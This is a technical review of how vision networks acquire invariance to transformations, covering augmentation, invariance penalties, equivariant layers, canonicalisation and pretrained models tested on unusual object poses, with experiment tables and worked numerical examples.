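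For a ResNet18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, representational similarity analysis, which correlates two similarity matrices, scored 0.98 out of 1. Centred kernel alignment, another popular way to compare such matrices, scored 0.90, and SVCCA scored only 0.40. With three groups of five networks, random ratings would score about 0.29. SVCCA uses the same two mathematical techniques as SEIS, but it compares different networks, and usually does so by filter instead of by position.

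Similarity matrices can therefore detect the effects of augmentation very well, despite the problem that Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth identified. But a measure that detects these effects well can be poor at detecting other differences. Among ResNet18 networks trained with the same augmentation, representational similarity analysis correlated only 0.06 with differences in accuracy and 0.12 with differences in the predicted probabilities. No measure was consistently best across all the tests and types of network.

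For images, Klabunde and colleagues varied only the random noise and gave every group the same kinds of random crops and flips, so their test does not show whether the measures would detect different amounts of shifting or rotation. The test also compares responses to unaltered images, so the matrices contain no similarities between a photograph and its own views. They can show that augmentation changed a network, but not whether it made the network more invariant. A matrix with several views of each photograph would show this directly, because an invariant network would respond to all views of the same photograph in nearly the same way.

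## Does robust recognition depend on invariant representations?

A network could learn to recognise dogs in tilted photographs in two ways. It could develop features that respond to a dog's nose at any angle, or use separate filters for upright and tilted images and connect both sets to the label "dog". Both networks would be robust, so testing them on tilted dogs would not reveal which method each had learned. They should differ on animals that appeared only upright in training. A nose detector that works at any angle would also help with a tilted cat, but filters specialised for tilted dogs would not. Without invariant features, the training data might therefore have to include every kind of object under every transformation.

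### Transforming only some of the categories

Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment around this difference in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*. During training, they transformed the images from some of a dataset's categories half the time, for example by blurring them, and showed images from the remaining categories only in their original form. They then measured accuracy on transformed test images from both groups. The network always had to choose among all the categories, and it learned both groups at the same time. If it had learned one group after the other, it might have forgotten the transformation in between.

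They trained a modified AlexNet on FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 photographs of 388 people, and treated each person as a category. The 12 transformations were greyscale, hue reversal, narrowing to half width, rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps fine detail such as edges), horizontal and vertical edge filters, contrast inversion, and two kinds of noise. They also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with only blur, high-pass filtering and noise, because ImageNet photographs already vary in orientation, size, contrast and colour.

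These changes are much harsher than typical data augmentation. For instance, Zaidi and colleagues increased the blur until a network trained on ordinary faces recognised fewer than 10% of the blurred ones.

### Measuring only active neurons

A unit that detects dogs' noses has zero activity for a ship and also for a blurred ship. By a simple comparison it would be perfectly invariant, although it contributes nothing to recognising the ship. Zaidi and colleagues therefore measured each neuron's invariance only on images that activate it. They divided its activity by its maximum over all test images, and counted the neuron as active for an image if the result exceeded a threshold for either the original or the transformed version. If these two activities are a and b, the invariance for that image is

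h = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

For example, activities of 0.8 and 0.4 give an h of 1 − 0.4/1.2, or 0.67. Activities of 0.2 and 0.1 also give 0.67, because h depends only on their ratio. If the neuron falls silent when the image is blurred, h is 0. A neuron's overall score is the average of h over all the images that activate it.

Zaidi and colleagues chose the highest threshold at which silencing all the inactive neurons for each image lowered accuracy by about 1%. This was 0.1 for FaceScrub and 0.05 for ImageNet. At these values, only 10% to 20% of the neurons were active for a typical image. Silencing those neurons instead reduced accuracy to a very low level, though still above chance. The active neurons therefore account for nearly all of the network's ability to recognise transformed images, which justifies leaving out the others.

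### What happened as more categories were transformed

When only a few categories were transformed in training, the networks recognised transformed images from those categories very well but did poorly on those from other categories. Neurons in the next-to-last layer showed almost no invariance. A network can therefore be robust on the categories transformed in training without having invariant representations.

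As training included more transformed categories, invariance increased, and so did accuracy on the categories included only in their original form. The neurons became about equally invariant for both groups. For every transformation, networks with more invariant neurons were also more accurate on transformed images from the categories that had not been transformed in training. Accuracy on the categories that had been transformed did not depend on invariance in this way.

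Robustness spread further for some transformations than for others. For colour changes, transforming a few categories was enough, probably because ordinary photographs already vary in lighting. Robustness to blur and other filters also spread well once many categories were transformed. For rotations, accuracy on the remaining people rose by only a few percentage points. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that rotation is harder because it rearranges the parts of an object, so the network has to relate parts that are far apart. A filter, by contrast, changes each small patch in the same way.

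They conclude that invariance drives robustness on the other categories. The correlation fits this, but the number of transformed categories could also affect invariance and accuracy separately. A stronger test would change invariance directly, for instance with an invariance term, while keeping the categories the same.

### When the transformation gives away the label

The networks' accuracy on transformed images was close to 100% when very few categories were transformed, and it fell as the number grew. Zaidi and colleagues think the networks used the transformation itself to identify the category. If only one of 388 people ever appears blurred, a network can recognise that person from the blur alone. The errors support this, because the networks mostly mistook blurred faces of people who had not appeared blurred in training for people who had.

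This makes the experiment an unusually hard test of whether invariance emerges. In Achille and Soatto's terms, the blur is no longer a nuisance, because it carries information about the label. A network invariant to blur would lose that information, so staying sensitive to blur lowers the classification loss. Ordinary data augmentation doesn't have this effect, because it transforms all classes alike.

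The same incentive may explain a result from Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*. They fine-tuned 11 pretrained networks on rendered images of objects from 54 categories and varied one property at a time, such as pose, size or the colour of the light. When training included no variation, varying a property in the test images lowered accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points. When training included variation in half of the categories, the average gap for the other half was 50 points. For the colour of the light, the gap grew from 3 points to 50. The networks may have stopped tolerating coloured light because they learned that it ruled out the categories trained without it.

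Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this explanation, and overfitting may also contribute. The gaps for position and lighting colour reached nearly 40 points when 5% of individual objects varied in training. Variation in some categories helped only with other categories that were very similar to them.

### Why a missing view can be hard to infer

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits in eight orientations but left out the upright view of one digit, such as the 5. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing view than on new images of views included in training. Training for more than 1,000 epochs did not help, but using more closely spaced angles did.

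Their explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, the fixed similarity formula from Gerken and Kessel's proof. Consider two digits in N orientations each, with labels of +1 and −1, and leave one of the 2N images out. If the two digits' images alternate evenly around a circle, the error on the missing image is

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all 2N images. Each corresponds to a regular pattern around the circle, and λ_N corresponds to the pattern that switches sign from one image to the next, as the labels do. The angle brackets denote the average over all patterns.

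Two digits, each in two orientations, give four images. Suppose an image has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to the same digit in the other orientation, and 0.2 to each image of the other digit. The eigenvalues are then 1.9, 0.5, 0.5 and λ_N = 1.1. The error is 0.91/1.36 = 0.67, so the network predicts 0.33 instead of 1, which still has the correct sign. Swapping the similarities of 0.5 and 0.2 raises the error to 2.5, so the network predicts −1.5, the wrong digit.

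The network thus recognises a missing view if it resembles the digit's other views closely enough compared with images of the other digit. More angles help because the missing view then has a more similar neighbour. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism to learn from some classes that rotation does not matter and apply this to others. An exception is an architecture that is already invariant. If a convolutional network averages its final feature maps, all shifted copies of an image are equally similar to one another, and the error for a missing shift is zero.

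The theory assumes that a network's features do not change during training. It matched the behaviour of ordinary trained networks on digits, but Perin and Deny acknowledge that networks might learn such symmetries under other conditions, such as with more complex images.

### From common classes to rare ones

Invariance learned from large classes can also fail to transfer to classes with few images, even when the images in every class are transformed. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, used handwritten Japanese characters from 49 classes, with 4,828 training images in the largest class and five in the smallest. They gave each image one random rotation, background brightness or stroke thickness, depending on the experiment. They then used the KL divergence to measure how much transforming test images changed the predicted probabilities.

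For all three transformations, predictions changed more for smaller classes. Showing the rare images more often reduced the difference but did not remove it. In a control experiment, every class had the same number of original characters, and larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies of them. The pattern was the same, so the variety of transformations matters even when the number of originals is equal.

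In this study the transformation gave no systematic clue to the label, so such clues cannot explain every failure of invariance to transfer across classes. However, Zhou and colleagues measured invariance only in the predictions. The hidden features could be equally invariant for common and rare classes, with the differences arising in the final classifier.

Their remedy, generative invariance transfer, trains a second network to produce variations of an image, for example with different lighting or backgrounds. This generator learns from the whole dataset without class labels, so it can apply variation from common classes to rare ones. The classifier then trains on the altered images with their original labels. The table gives accuracy with every class weighted equally. For both columns, training used a loss designed for unbalanced data and sampled rare classes more often in its later stages.

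| Dataset | Without generator | With generator |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, varied background | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| Characters, varied strokes | 50.4% | 56.8% |
| Traffic signs | 77.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100, unbalanced | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, unbalanced | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| iNaturalist | 57.5% | 53.1% |

The generator's images were of lower quality than the originals and could harm performance on large classes, so outside the character experiments Zhou and colleagues altered only images from small classes. The drop on iNaturalist comes from a single run, and they suggest it occurred because the generator could not preserve the differences between the dataset's 8,142 species. With the ordinary classification loss, a standard set of hand-designed transformations outperformed the generator on both CIFAR datasets, by 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points.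 Someone who already knows the relevant transformations may therefore get better results by applying them directly to every class. Zhou and colleagues did not try the generator on rotation because they knew of no similar model that had learned to rotate images.

### Features that extend to new objects

The results are more favourable when networks are tested on objects whose labels they never learned. In *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained seven convolutional networks to classify rendered objects from ten classes. Each network saw its training objects under one kind of transformation: shift, rotation, scale, brightness, contrast or viewpoint. They then compared the networks' representations of objects from ten new classes before and after the same kind of transformation. They report strong invariance,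 even after training on only 50 objects.

They also trained a network to decide whether two images show the same object, a task where guessing would be 50% accurate. On objects from new classes, the network was more than 90% accurate for every transformation except viewpoint. On photographs of real objects, accuracy was about four percentage points lower, except for viewpoint, where it was 16 points lower. The rendered objects had no texture and stood on a black background, so matching them was easier than recognising objects in ordinary photographs.

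These results need not contradict those of Zaidi and colleagues. Biscione and Bowers transformed every training class, so the transformation did not help predict the label. They also avoided training the classifiers on the new classes, because this could have made the networks forget their invariance. Invariant features can therefore extend to new objects even if a classifier trained on only a few views of those objects would not fully use the features.

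*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) more directly challenges Perin and Deny's conclusion. Cooper and colleagues trained networks to tell apart 50 individual objects, such as aeroplanes, showing some in all orientations and the rest only in a narrow set. The networks got better at recognising the second group in new orientations as the first group grew from 10 objects to 40, although the total number of training images stayed the same. This worked only for orientations that look like a familiar view rotated within the image plane. Cooper and colleagues suggest that some neurons detect features that both groups share, and that the network learns from the first group to recognise these features in many orientations.

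Here too, an unfamiliar orientation was a clue to the label because only the first group appeared in it, but robustness to rotation still spread. Zaidi and colleagues may have found so little transfer because they used only a quarter turn and a half turn, whereas Cooper and colleagues covered the whole range of angles. The two experiments also differ in their images and tasks, so this explanation is uncertain.

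Kvinge and colleagues tested whether invariance extends to unfamiliar kinds of images. Using their networks trained on rotated digits, they measured the equivariance deviation of the features on noisy, blurred and inverted digits, other handwritten characters, and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Even on these images, the features were clearly more invariant to rotation than those of untrained networks. Measured by Euclidean distance, building rotations into the architecture added comparatively little invariance.

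Kvinge and colleagues describe this extension as mild, and warn that insensitivity can be mistaken for invariance on very unfamiliar images too. Normalising by the distances between those images only partly prevents this. For example, features from a digit classifier could separate photographs by overall brightness and be invariant to rotation, but still be useless for recognising dogs.

### Consequences for the three views

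The experiments on partly transformed data show that training on labels can leave a network without invariance, but they give only indirect support for an invariance term, because neither Zaidi and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues trained with one. Anyone who can blur images to compute the term can also blur the images in every category, which removes the problem in Zaidi's experiment. The term might be more useful when transformed views exist for only some objects, such as photographs of a few products under different lighting.

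Tests on three-dimensional point clouds suggest that the benefit of an invariance loss may also be narrow. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compares ten architectures with and without this loss on corruptions not used in training. The loss raised accuracy by an average of 13.4 percentage points on simulated lidar scans and 10.5 on partly hidden objects, but hardly at all on most other corruptions. Accuracy on a corruption improved only if the corruption resembled one used in training and the network without the loss had room to improve.

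Whether varied data is enough depends on the kind of variety. Training on transformed images from many categories made networks more invariant without an extra loss term, and the resulting features could extend to new objects. But a large dataset may still lack this variety, for example if most of its rotated objects belong to a few classes. This is a particular concern for rotation, because robustness to it spread less reliably than robustness to colour changes or blur.

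Methods that keep track of the transformation support the third view, that full invariance is the wrong aim. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) adds operators that act on a network's representation the way shifts or rotations act on the image. The method estimates the transformation by comparing representations with stored references. When the network was trained on a limited range of shifts or rotations, its accuracy stayed nearly constant outside that range. Without the operators, accuracy fell rapidly for unfamiliar combinations of shifts. Operators learned from data worked about as well as predefined ones.

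Another approach is to undo the transformation before recognition, so that the recognition network does not need to be invariant itself. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses large pretrained models to bring an image into a more familiar form, without dataset-specific training. Unlike ordinary classifiers, both methods have an explicit procedure for handling the transformation.

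## What the extra term adds beyond extra views, and whether architecture does better

A loss term that compares views of a photograph needs at least two of them in the same batch. Adding the term therefore means that the network receives several views of each photograph per weight update, and that its loss rises when its responses to them differ. Either change could improve the network, so an experiment needs three versions of it to separate their effects: one trained on single views, one on several views without the term, and one on several views with the term.

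### The control that the first experiments lacked

Hernández-García and colleagues compared each baseline network only with a version that used both the similarity term and several views of each image per batch. The baselines used standard augmentation, which *Data augmentation invariance*, Hernández-García's thesis chapter on the method, calls "epoch-wise". They did not test the extra views without the term, so All-CNN's gain of about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 could come from the term, the extra views or both.

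The number of weight updates might also differ. If each batch held only 16 different photographs, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images would take 3,125 updates instead of 391. Over 350 passes, the network with the term would make eight times as many updates as the baseline. The reported 10% increase in training time makes this unlikely, but the papers do not define an epoch for these batches.

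### Splitting the gain in two

In 2019, Hoffer and colleagues proposed filling batches with several augmented copies of each image, an idea that Hernández-García and colleagues cite as similar to their own. In 2021, Fort and colleagues offered an explanation of why it helps. With one view per photograph, each weight update depends partly on which view the program draws. If a crop of a dog photograph misses the head, the update may point in an unhelpful direction, and averaging over several crops reduces this noise. Fort and colleagues found that the noise from single views slows training and that drawing several views lowers test error.

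Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, trained all three versions. Their penalty is the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities for two views, averaged over all pairs of views and added to the loss with a weight of 1. They kept the number of views per batch fixed and searched for the best learning rate and training length separately for each number of views per photograph. The table shows test accuracy. "Several" means 16 views on CIFAR-100 and eight on ImageNet.

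| Network and data | One view | Several views | Several views and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 74.1% | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| NF-ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78.2% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| NFNet-F0, ImageNet | 80.3% | 81.3% | 81.9% |

The extra views account for at least half of the total gain in every row. Comparing only the first and last columns, which is the comparison available for data augmentation invariance, would overstate the penalty's effect two- to threefold. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over five runs that varied little. Each ImageNet figure comes from a single run, but both networks show the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, the penalty's benefit stayed about the same when Botev and colleagues made the network up to four times as wide or nearly twice as deep.

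Without the penalty, raising the number of views from one to 16 improved accuracy but barely changed how much the predictions differed between views. Adding the penalty reduced those differences. This suggests that the similarity term did produce the higher invariance scores in Hernández-García's networks, even if it was not responsible for all of their accuracy. The inference is not certain, because Botev and colleagues measured and penalised differences in the predictions, whereas data augmentation invariance acts on hidden layers.

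Ordinary augmentation also makes hidden layers somewhat more invariant. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) compares ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with and without a given transformation, over ten runs. In all but the first one or two layers, the transformation changed the features less if the network had trained on it. The improvement was largest in the first block of layers and in the final averaging layer. This result, too, compares trained networks with each other rather than with raw pixels, so it does not contradict the flat invariance scores.

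### Do the individual predictions need to agree?

A network can also become invariant by averaging its logits over many views of a photograph and making one prediction from the result. The average hardly depends on which view the network started from, even if the individual logits differ widely. Botev and colleagues tested whether this averaging is good enough.

Suppose a network classifies images as "dog" or "cat", and its logit for "dog" exceeds its logit for "cat" by 2 for each of two views of a dog. In a second network, the difference is 6 for one view and −2 for the other. The average difference is 2 for both networks, so the cross-entropy loss computed from the averaged logits is 0.13 for both. Ordinary training instead computes a loss for each view and averages the losses, which gives 0.13 for the first network and 1.06 for the second. Ordinary training therefore already penalizes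 this kind of disagreement between views, and averaging the logits removes that penalty.

With NF-ResNet-101 on ImageNet, training on averaged logits gave 69.6% accuracy and training on averaged probabilities gave 76.6%, both below the 78.2% from single views. These figures come from tests on one central crop per photograph. Averaging the losses did better on this test, and also when Botev and colleagues averaged predictions over several views at test time, which is closer to how the other two networks were trained. With a KL penalty on individual predictions, all three kinds of averaging reached 80.1% to 80.4%. They conclude that the gains come from agreement between individual predictions. This is the best evidence that an explicit invariance term can improve accuracy on ordinary photographs, though the term adds less than one percentage point to averaging the losses.

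Averaging over views at test time raised accuracy by about two percentage points or more in the experiments without a penalty. That is a larger gain than the penalty gave, but the network has to process each test image 8 or 16 times.

None of the networks in the table uses batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using their mean and spread over the current batch. Botev and colleagues avoided it because the results then depend strongly on which images share a batch. They reproduced an earlier finding by Nabarro and colleagues, that averaging logits or probabilities helps, but only with the batch-normalised ResNet18 from that study. Batch normalisation may also affect the results for data augmentation invariance, because DenseNet and the wide residual network normally use it, and eight views per photograph leave fewer distinct photographs in each batch to estimate the mean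 and spread. DenseNet's loss of 0.9 percentage points could therefore come partly from the composition of the batches. Training it on eight views without the similarity term would test this.

### Three kinds of training on point clouds

The point-cloud benchmark in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, from November 2026, also tested augmentation without the invariance loss. Its objects are sets of 1,024 points in three dimensions, not photographs. The ten architectures learned to classify objects from ten classes under three kinds of training:

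- **Baseline.** The network learns from objects with ordinary augmentation, including moderate rotations.
- **Augmentation only.** The program also turns some objects to arbitrary orientations, adds noise to others and hides part of a few. The network learns to classify all of them.
- **Invariance loss.** The network classifies only the objects without these alterations. The loss adds 0.5 × (1 − cosine similarity) between an object's representation and that of its rotated copy, and does the same for a noisy copy and a partly hidden one.

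The last two kinds of training used the same number of altered copies. The test used 15 corruptions from a separate benchmark, each at five strengths. The table gives average accuracy on the corrupted objects, with the best result for each architecture in bold.

| Architecture | Baseline | Augmentation only | Invariance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 66.3% | 69.0% | **76.6%** |
| PointNet++ | 75.6% | **84.6%** | 80.1% |
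| DGCNN | **80.6%** | 77.6% | 78.8% |
| PointMLP | 76.2% | 76.2% | **82.3%** |
| PointTransformer | **77.8%** | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| RIConv | 73.2% | 79.2% | **80.7%** |
| RIConv++ | 77.5% | **82.9%** | 82.3% |
| RISurConv | **69.1%** | 52.9% | 60.9% |
| VN-PointNet | 60.1% | **65.6%** | 60.1% |
| VN-DGCNN | **64.6%** | 56.1% | 60.6% |
| Average | 72.1% | 72.1% | 74.0% |

Augmentation alone was best for three architectures and the invariance loss for three others, while the other four did best with neither. Some of these differences could be chance, since each figure comes from one training run. PointNet++ averaged 82.3% over three runs with the invariance loss, so the advantage of augmentation alone may be closer to two points than to 4.5. For RIConv++, the difference is too small to matter. The invariance loss's lead for PointNet is less likely to be chance, because three runs averaged 75.5%,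 still well above 69.0%.

RISurConv's poor results come from unstable training. Its accuracy on uncorrupted objects fell from 89.2% to about 75% with the invariance loss and to 73% with augmentation alone, so the altered copies seem to be the cause. Introducing the loss gradually over the first ten epochs solved the problem, but the same schedule worsened results for three of the eight architectures tested with it.

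The pattern is clearer for the corruptions. The next table shows how much each kind of training changed accuracy relative to the baseline, in percentage points, averaged over the ten architectures.

| Corruption | Baseline accuracy | Augmentation only | Invariance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated lidar scan | 36.4% | +17.0 | +13.4 |
| Partly hidden object | 43.4% | +12.3 | +10.5 |
| Impulse noise | 69.6% | +4.3 | +5.8 |
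| Gaussian noise | 88.3% | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Added points (upsampling) | 75.3% | −2.2 | +2.3 |
| Rotation | 82.0% | −5.4 | −1.3 |
| Shear | 79.4% | −5.6 | −1.1 |
| Distortion (three kinds) | about 79% | −5.5 to −5.8 | −0.7 to −1.1 |
| Background points | 29.9% | −1.9 | −1.4 |

The large gains on lidar scans and hidden objects come from the altered copies, not the invariance loss, since augmentation alone produced gains at least as large. But training with the invariance loss did less harm to accuracy on other corruptions than augmentation alone did.

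Even that advantage may not be due to the penalty. With augmentation only, the network had to classify heavily altered objects, whereas with the invariance loss it classified only mildly altered ones. This could explain why the network trained with the invariance loss stayed accurate on sheared or slightly distorted objects. A fourth version that classifies the altered copies and also penalises differences between them would isolate the penalty's effect, as Botev and colleagues did for photographs.

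### Building invariance into the network

Even an effective penalty makes a network only approximately invariant, because training trades it off against the classification loss and applies it only to the training images and the transformations sampled. Duan and Montúfar proved for linear networks that the penalty produces exact invariance only as its weight grows without limit. In practice, a large weight can greatly reduce accuracy. In the point-cloud benchmark, raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 made PointNet++ almost insensitive to noise but reduced its accuracy on clean objects from 82.0% to 47.3%. The same weight did not cause such a drop for PointNet and RIConv, so the risk depends on the architecture.

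An architecture can instead guarantee exact invariance for every image, including images unlike the training data. The guarantee holds before training starts and requires no extra loss term to be balanced against the classification loss.

**Anti-aliased downsampling** is the mildest change to the architecture. It makes a network less sensitive to small shifts but doesn't guarantee invariance. In the earlier example, max-pooling turned the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, but into 1, 1, 1, 1 after a shift by one place. Zhang's 2019 method adds a blur between the two steps of max-pooling, which are taking the larger value in each adjacent pair and keeping every second result. The first step gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The blur then replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, which gives 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, repeated once. Keeping every second value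 gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original sequence and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The blur reduces the mean squared difference between the two outputs from 0.5 to about 0.06.

A fixed blur adds no adjustable weights and little computation. It smooths away some fine detail, however, and does nothing for rotation or brightness.

**Group-equivariant layers** handle rotations the way convolutions handle shifts. Cohen and Welling introduced them in 2016 for quarter turns and reflections. The network applies each filter in four orientations and keeps all four results. Suppose a filter that detects a dog's ear has strongest responses of 5, 1, 2 and 1 in the four orientations. Rotating the photograph by 90 degrees changes them to 1, 5, 1 and 2, which are the same numbers shifted by one place. Later layers share their weights so that this order is preserved. Averaging over positions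 and orientations at the end gives 2.25 in both cases, so the output is invariant.

Quarter turns are a special case because they move every pixel of a square image exactly onto another pixel. A 10-degree tilt does not, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Transformers are harder to make equivariant, because they divide an image into patches and add a code for each patch's position. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) redesigns each component. For instance, patches that a quarter turn moves onto each other, such as the four corners, share a position code. The paper proves that the resulting networks are exactly equivariant. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with the number of adjustable weights in millions.

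| Network | Standard | Rotations built in | Reflections built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, tiny | 74.3% (6) | 74.4% (8) | 74.6% (7) |
| ViT, small | 78.2% (22) | not listed | 78.7% (17) |
| ViT, base | 77.2% (87) | not listed | 80.3% (38) |
| Swin, tiny | 81.0% (28) | 82.1% (28) | 81.1% (31) |

Building in the symmetry never lowered accuracy, even though ImageNet photographs are mostly upright. The base ViT gained 3.1 points, but its standard version was a weak baseline. It did worse than the small ViT, which has a quarter of the weights, and Fu and colleagues list DeiT-B, a transformer of almost the same size, at 81.8%. The standard version was probably overfitting, and sharing weights reduced the problem. The symmetric version has fewer adjustable weights but is not proportionally faster, because it still multiplies by full-size matrices in which the shared values repeat.

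*A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) extends the approach to other sets of rotations and reflections. With hexagonal patches, a transformer can be equivariant to turns of 60 degrees. In experiments with small training sets of aerial images, equivariance could improve accuracy for a given number of weights, but Ông and Bökman call these results preliminary.

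### Turning the image before classifying it

Canonicalisation converts every image to a standard pose, such as upright, before passing it to an unchanged classifier. If all rotated copies of a photograph become exactly the same picture, any classifier gives them the same label.

FoCAL, the method in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, generates candidate versions of an image, such as eight rotations, and uses two pretrained models to give each one an energy, which is lower for more typical-looking pictures:

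E = γ₁ E_CLIP + γ₂ E_diff

The CLIP part is low if the candidate matches one class description much better than it matches the average description. For the other part, the program adds noise to the candidate and measures how accurately Stable Diffusion, an image generator, predicts that noise. Stable Diffusion tends to predict it better for the kinds of pictures it was trained on. The program passes the candidate with the lowest energy to the classifier. Rotating a photograph by 90 degrees only reorders its eight candidates, so the program chooses the same one.

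This argument requires a transformation that can be undone, but it does not require the energy to be invariant. A change of viewpoint cannot be fully undone, because a photograph of the back of a chair does not show the front, so the invariance is only approximate in that case. An invariant choice can also be consistently wrong. If the energy favours an upside-down version of an image, the classifier receives every copy of that image upside down.

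FoCAL covers a much wider range of changes than equivariant layers, including changes in lighting, in colour and from day to night. On rotated images, it matched or outperformed PRLC, an earlier method that trains a canonicaliser for a specific task. On rendered 3D objects, its accuracy from the hardest viewpoints was about 50% higher than a fine-tuned CLIP model's without FoCAL.

The search adds a lot of computation at test time. For continuous changes, it typically needs 50 to 100 candidates, and scoring each one usually takes five to ten Stable Diffusion steps. Classifying a single photograph therefore takes roughly 250 to 1,000 runs of the model.

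Canonicalisation can also make a network's output jump. If a picture looks almost equally typical upright and upside down, a tiny change in its pixels can reverse the choice of orientation, and the classifier then receives the picture the other way up. Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, avoid this by selecting the best-scoring pose separately for each class. If "horse" scores 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 in four orientations and "dog" scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the network compares the best scores, 0.9 and 0.5, and answers "horse". If a small change to the picture shifts each score by at most 0.01, the best score for each class also shifts by at most 0.01, so the output doesn't jump. The network uses the same procedure during training and never has to learn rotation invariance. This method outperformed augmentation,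 ordinary canonicalisation and equivariant architectures on molecules, proteins and point clouds, while the paper uses rotated pictures of animals only to illustrate the idea.

### Built-in and trained invariance compared

An invariance term can cover any change that a program can generate, including noise and missing parts, which no exact symmetry describes. It adds computation during training but not during prediction. Equivariant layers cover only a few transformations, so they would have to be clearly better at those to justify giving up this flexibility.

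The point-cloud benchmark tests rotation directly. RIConv++ computes its features relative to axes that turn with the object. After training with the invariance loss, it was between 90.7% and 94.7% accurate in a test of 36 angles about each of four axes. The vector-neuron networks, VN-PointNet and VN-DGCNN, each kept exactly the same accuracy at every angle. Five standard architectures were trained with the invariance loss and a much wider range of rotations than before. Their accuracy was also nearly flat across angles, but lower. On average, PointMLP was 3.7 percentage points behind RIConv++, and PointNet++ was 10.4 points behind.

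The gap for PointNet++ was already 10.3 points on unrotated objects. Learning to handle all angles therefore lowered accuracy everywhere, rather than failing at unusual angles. For DGCNN, the wider range of rotations reduced accuracy on clean objects from 95.0% to 84.7%. In the benchmark, PointNet++ also did as well at angles between the augmentation steps as at the steps themselves. This is weak evidence that the network could generalize to angles missing from training, because the invariance loss had already used arbitrary rotations.

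Exact invariance did not guarantee high accuracy either. VN-PointNet was 5.4 points behind RIConv++ on average, further than PointMLP with its trained invariance.

Built-in invariance had a different drawback, greater sensitivity to noise. Without the invariance loss, increasing the noise from its mildest to its harshest level lowered the accuracy of RIConv++ by 62 percentage points, compared with 11 for DGCNN. Noise moves the points from which RIConv++ computes its axes, so all the features measured from those axes change.

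A simple form of canonicalisation, which turned each object so that its directions of greatest spread lined up with fixed axes, had the same weakness. It made the standard networks almost perfectly insensitive to rotation, but lowered their average accuracy from 91.3% to 73.7% on clean objects and from 68.3% to 52.7% on very noisy ones. The networks had not trained on objects in these poses, so retraining might recover some of the loss.

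Combining the invariance loss with a rotation-invariant architecture worked better than relying on the architecture alone. With the loss, RIConv++ improved from 30.3% to 83.0% on very noisy objects and kept its built-in invariance to rotation. Training used the same kind of noise, which favours this result. On the separate set of 15 corruptions, three runs of RIConv++ with the loss averaged 82.1%, about the same as PointNet++ with the loss (82.3%), and varied less.

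## How large pretrained vision models respond to transformations

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from about a million photographs or fewer, while current vision encoders learn from hundreds of millions or more. These larger collections show objects at more angles and sizes than ImageNet does, so training on them might have fixed failures like the label changes that Azulay and Weiss found after one-pixel shifts. Developers connect many of the current encoders to language models to make vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures.

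Whether a vision model should represent an image and its rotated copy identically depends on the task. Suppose a model receives a photograph of a chair and a copy rotated by 30 degrees. A representation that was the same at every angle would be enough to name the chair in the copy or to judge whether the two pictures show the same object. But the model couldn't use it to work out how far the copy had been rotated, because it would not distinguish 30 degrees from 120.

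### Naming objects in unusual poses

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on rendered images of 17 objects. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower in unusual poses than in nearly upright ones. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop. Even this network labelled only about 75% of the images correctly when the objects were both rotated about three axes and rescaled. For most networks, accuracy under both changes was close to the product of the accuracies under each change alone. For example, a network with 90% accuracy under one change and 80% under the other would have about 72% under both.

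Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) included vision-language models in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects and gave two possible names for each image, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Tested in 2024 | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
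| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |

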